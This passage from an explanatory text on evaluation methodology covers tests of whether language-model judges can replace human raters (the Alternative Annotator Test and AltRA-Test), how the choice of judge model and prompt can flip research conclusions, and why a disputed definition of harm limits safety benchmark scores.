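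In Fiedler's biology comparison, only the prediction-powered method put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead as about 14 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler concludes that when a judge is this poor, researchers should weaken their claims instead of looking for a better formula.

### Deciding whether a model can replace a rater

Both corrections keep people involved in measuring each result. A team may instead want to know whether a model can take over the labelling. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with individual raters. The test needs at least three people to label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. It works as follows:

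1. Leave out one rater. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who agree with the model and the share who agree with the person left out.
2. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's figure is higher than the person's figure minus an allowance, ε (epsilon), for the model's lower cost.
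4. Repeat this for every rater and adjust for having run several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the raters.

Suppose three people label the wedding question, two as harmless and one as harmful, and the model labels it harmless. When the person who chose "harmful" is left out, the model agrees with both remaining raters and that person agrees with neither, so the model wins. When either of the others is left out, the model and that person each agree with one of the two remaining raters, so they tie.

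Suppose that over 100 items the model wins 8, a rater wins 12 and they tie on 80. The model's figure is then 88% and the rater's is 92%. The model succeeds against this rater with an allowance of 0.15 (p ≈ 0.008, before the adjustment for several tests) but fails with an allowance of 0.1 (p ≈ 0.09). A model can therefore pass even if it is slightly worse than the people it replaces.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because replacing experts saves the most money. They also say that the choice can depend on the consequences of mistakes, which is a good reason to use a smaller allowance for a benchmark about serious harm, even if the raters are expensive.

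On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the models they tested passed, though often only on some aspects of the task. They warn that a team could make a model pass by choosing weak raters, so teams should always report how well their raters agreed. If a team has only one expert, it can test whether the model matches the expert better than non-experts do.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed the requirement that the same people label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label and measures how agreement changes. The model passes if, allowing for sampling error, disagreement rises by less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough. EUDAIMONIA and *MHSafeEval* had only two human raters per item, too few for this test, but BabelSafe had ten.

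Across 20 datasets, the 18 models passed the test in 35% of cases with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 47% with the best prompt for each case. None passed on a dataset about hate speech. Omar and colleagues checked the test itself on photographs with known labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

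They also ran the test on part of DICES, a dataset of safety ratings from people with varied backgrounds. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters. When a model had to pass separately for each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, only Google's Gemma 3 12B passed. The other three failed for Latinx raters. Agreement among all the raters was only 0.20 on Krippendorff's alpha. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only at that level or above, because even a model that labels at random can pass when alpha is below 0.1.

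### How the choice of judge can change a conclusion

A team usually has several models and prompts to choose from, and different choices can lead to different findings. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often these choices lead to a wrong conclusion in social science. The title refers to p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. The researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing on economics than another's. They compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

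The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models for half. In most of these errors, the model's labels missed a real effect. Someone who wanted a particular result could choose among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt to produce a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. They could also get a significant result in the opposite direction for 68.3% of the real differences.

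The 31% includes hypotheses for which the human labels give a p-value just below 0.05 and the model's labels give one just above it. Errors were most common near that threshold and less common when differences were large, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly a third of comparisons between chatbots are wrong. Still, comparing how often two chatbots give unsafe answers is the same kind of test, and the leading models' safety scores are often close.

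Agreement among people was unrelated to the risk of a wrong conclusion. When the team used just 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false discoveries was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when it mixed human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections brought false discoveries down to the intended level, but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. A benchmark team that corrects its scores may therefore no longer be able to tell two models apart.

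Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt before seeing the results, and reporting every combination tried. A safety team could do this by choosing its judge with one hand-labelled sample and measuring the judge's errors with a fresh one.

### What no formula repairs

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the people who wrote the judge's instructions also label the sample by them, they may repeat the judge's mistakes. When both call the wedding question "harmful", the check counts this as agreement, and the judge's measured specificity is too high. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that models and people share. Calderon and colleagues allow experienced researchers to serve as raters, but a pass would then show only that the model can stand in for one of the researchers.

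A disputed definition of harm causes a different problem, because labels can match the definition perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of defining an unsafe answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that rule without error, and the score would still not measure safety. In a less obvious case, Beyer and colleagues note that AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries, and they argue that no definition of harm is valid everywhere. They recommend limiting jailbreak tests to content that most or all developers consider harmful, which avoids many disputes but leaves borderline requests untested.

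In the example with 200 hand-labelled answers, the authors called 19 unsafe, and the estimate was 8.9%. If outside raters had called 40 of them unsafe, the same formula and weight would have given 19.4%. More labels from either group would narrow the margin of error around that group's figure, but wouldn't remove the difference between the two figures. The team would have to publish both, or explain whose definition of harm the benchmark uses.
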